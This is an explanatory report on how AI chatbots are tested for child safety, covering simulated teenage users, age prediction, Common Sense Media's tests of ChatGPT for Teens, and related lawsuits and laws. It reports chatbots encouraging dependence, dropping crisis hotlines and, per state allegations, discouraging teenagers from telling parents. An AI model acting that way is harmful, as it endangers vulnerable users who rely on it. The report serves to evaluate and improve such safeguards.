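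Mock and colleagues told their simulator to write short, casual messages like a teenager texting. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each conversation rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times. These ratings are encouraging, but there were only 12, and no teenagers checked the messages. The clinicians mostly know teenagers from clinics and schools, where teenagers are talking to an adult.

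A simulated teenager reveals things roughly when the script allows it, whereas a real one might make a joke, leave after one clumsy answer from the chatbot and come back a month later. This difference matters most when testing for dependence. A test of 20 exchanges can show whether a chatbot encourages dependence, for example by suggesting that it understands the child better than friends do, but not whether a child comes to depend on it.

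The grading also adds uncertainty. The grading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the judgments where a majority existed, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 replies to which a criterion did apply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is good enough to distinguish a chatbot that fails 14% of the time from one that fails 62%, but not to rank two chatbots that are a few points apart.

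Teenagers could safely improve the simulations by reading messages on ordinary subjects and marking the ones nobody their age would write. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) includes labelling what the user wants in each message as part of its framework for evaluating simulated users. A developer could label real teenagers' conversations the same way, with their consent, and look for requests the simulator never makes.

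Adults can also pose as teenagers. They test fewer cases than software but can follow up anything odd. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, did this with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. It reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently missed other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025). *Fundamentally Unsafe*, by Harrison Dupré, quotes the assessment's finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. Longer conversations went worse with both simulated users and human testers, so the effect is unlikely to come from the simulators alone.

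### Estimating who is a child

Many children give a false date of birth, so a service may not apply its protections for minors to them. Some companies therefore estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT and the age of the account among the signals it uses.

Even an accurate estimate makes a lot of mistakes at this scale. Take a service with 100 million users, 8% of them minors, and suppose that the estimate is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It misses 400,000 of the 8 million minors and restricts 4.6 million of the 92 million adults. About 38% of the people in the teen version are then adults. The company can trade one error for the other by changing how sure the system must be before it treats someone as an adult:

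| Setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% errors each way | 400,000 | 4.6 million |
| Stricter: 2% of minors missed, 12% of adults restricted | 160,000 | 11.0 million |
| Looser: 12% of minors missed, 2% of adults restricted | 960,000 | 1.8 million |

The error rates in the last two rows are invented, but 12% is also roughly the share of minors that OpenAI's system misclassified as adults, according to an early 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Decoder. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would mean around 12 million children misclassified. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

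The company says it applies the teen protections whenever it is unsure of someone's age. That is the right default, because wrongly restricted adults notice and complain, as they did in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026), while a 14-year-old with the adult version has no reason to report it. A company that judged its system by complaints would therefore hear mainly about restricted adults, and would loosen the setting when it ought to tighten it. To count the minors it misses, the company needs a sample of users whose ages it knows for certain.

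*Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) points out that ChatGPT lacks the obstacles that other services have, such as credit card checks, so age prediction is its first line of defence. J, who advises companies on youth safety, asks how accurate the prediction needs to be when an error can give a 13-year-old the adult version. None of OpenAI's public explanations of the system gives an accuracy target.

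#### Evasion and privacy

Testers need to check whether users can deliberately pass as older or younger than they are. Some teenagers will claim to be adults to avoid restrictions. Adults gain little by posing as teenagers to a chatbot that only becomes more cautious, but on a service with group chats, an adult classified as 15 could use that label to reach children.

Common Sense Media tested whether OpenAI would detect minors using ChatGPT accounts registered to adults. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from such accounts (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). They talked about puberty and middle-school homework, and later wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

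The test put the system at a slight disadvantage, because adults posing as children may still log on at the times adults do, and the new accounts offered little behaviour to go on. But the system doesn't need to infer age from behaviour when a user says they are 13. The model that writes the replies could use the stated age, but the system that sets the protections apparently did not. A developer can find this gap with very little testing of its own.

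An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by giving the verification company Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Teenagers who are placed correctly don't have to prove their age. To predict age, the system also analyses the behaviour of adults who gave their real age when they signed up. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy trade-off.

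### Teen versions of chatbots

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage real-world support, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent. The models should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualised role play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The last is relevant to abuse because abusers often rely on the child keeping quiet.

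ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users there if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The product adds settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features to the same ChatGPT rather than using a separate model. The results for SAFE-Teen's prompt therefore suggest that it may give fewer flirtatious or clingy replies but improve less in how it responds to hints of suicide.

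ChatGPT isn't supposed to imply that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about possible self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. A parent and child must both agree to the link, so the families who most need the alerts may be the least likely to get them. OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, told the Associated Press that the product should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls".

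OpenAI says it may contact emergency services if it can't reach a parent and its systems indicate a credible risk of imminent harm, according to the Cyberbullying Research Center. OpenAI has also published teen-safety policies that other developers can adopt.

Meta told Education Week (2025) that it trains its AIs not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways, and to connect them with expert support. It also said that Common Sense Media's 2025 test predated important updates. Companies often respond to outside tests this way, and they are often right, because their products change faster than testers can publish. They could show whether the updates worked by rerunning the same prompts on the new version and releasing the scores.

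### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media did rerun its prompts. It had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, and repeated the tests after the launch, with more than 4,000 prompts in all. Before either round, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 different mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the results for those prompts:

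| What ChatGPT did in its reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If each figure rested on only 201 replies, the margin of error on a change would be about 9 points, so the two 10-point falls are probably real but only just exceed it. The new mode may not have caused them, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) acknowledges. Replies also became about half as long, which left less room for a phone number. Common Sense Media welcomed the shorter messages as easier to read in a crisis, so OpenAI would do best to keep replies short and cut other content before the hotline number.

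ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, and it advised a user with signs of physical danger from an eating disorder to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But it fell below the testers' 95% threshold on three of the five most severe harms, and Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

#### The dispute over parental alerts

Testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. On one of these accounts, psychiatrists had judged 541 prompts serious enough for a crisis resource. Its two alerts came three hours and three days after the first such disclosure.

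OpenAI replied that an account must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. If so, it told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026), the findings were inaccurate. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the draft report. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, and stood by its interpretation.

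It doesn't say how many, and the strength of the test depends on that number. Its explanation is that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for weeks, so the length of the link could explain the difference just as well. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and only then disclosing a crisis.

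But OpenAI's objection applies only to the alerts, not the hotline figures. The three-hour delay is also a weakness, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the evening a child is in danger.

Tests of parental alerts should also include children whose parents should not be notified, and measure how many alerts go out anyway. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert to him might have put her in more danger. OpenAI says its staff review every flagged conversation before notifying a parent, which gives them a chance to notice such a risk.

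Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protections, which could bias it towards finding failures. However, the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, which would more likely encourage leniency, and the published method is detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Common Sense Media has also found better practice in its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, where an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their quality varies. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, and rates one of the most popular as an unacceptable risk.

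### Adults in crisis

An adult in danger gets none of the protections in a teen version. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she took her own life in early 2025, and her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. Her therapist hadn't known that she was suicidal. Developers test for such cases with simulated adults, as in *VERA-MH*. Long conversations are a problem with adults too, and Mock and colleagues cite research suggesting that models become less accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation goes on. The right response is also less clear for adults, because a company can't simply alert a parent. The model's reply therefore matters more, and testers should hold it to at least as high a standard as a reply to a teenager.

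### Lawsuits and laws

Families have sued over several of these failures. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports dozens of private suits that blame ChatGPT for suicides, mental health crises or violence. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends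 or the authorities. No court has ruled on these allegations, and some may concern events from before ChatGPT's teen version. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "no system is perfect" and the company would keep working with experts to improve its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the states rely on consumer protection law. Part of the states' case is that OpenAI misled people about how well it had tested ChatGPT. If the states win, developers will have good reason to make sure that their claims about testing are true. Developers may also make fewer claims, since publishing no test results avoids the risk of misleading people with them.

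Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors. It stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. When it put its platform up for sale, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. But it can exclude only the users it has identified as minors, so the sale could include years of private conversations from a 14-year-old it took for an adult.

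Laws written for chatbots are newer and require little testing. California's SB 243, as passed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a similar procedure for suicide and self-harm. Neither law, as passed, requires companies to test their chatbots on simulated children before release. From July 2027 California will collect the number of times each operator referred someone to a crisis service, but a company could report thousands of referrals and still have missed most of the users who needed one. To measure how many were missed, the state would need results from a test such as Common Sense Media's, in which psychiatrists decided in advance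 which prompts called for a crisis resource.
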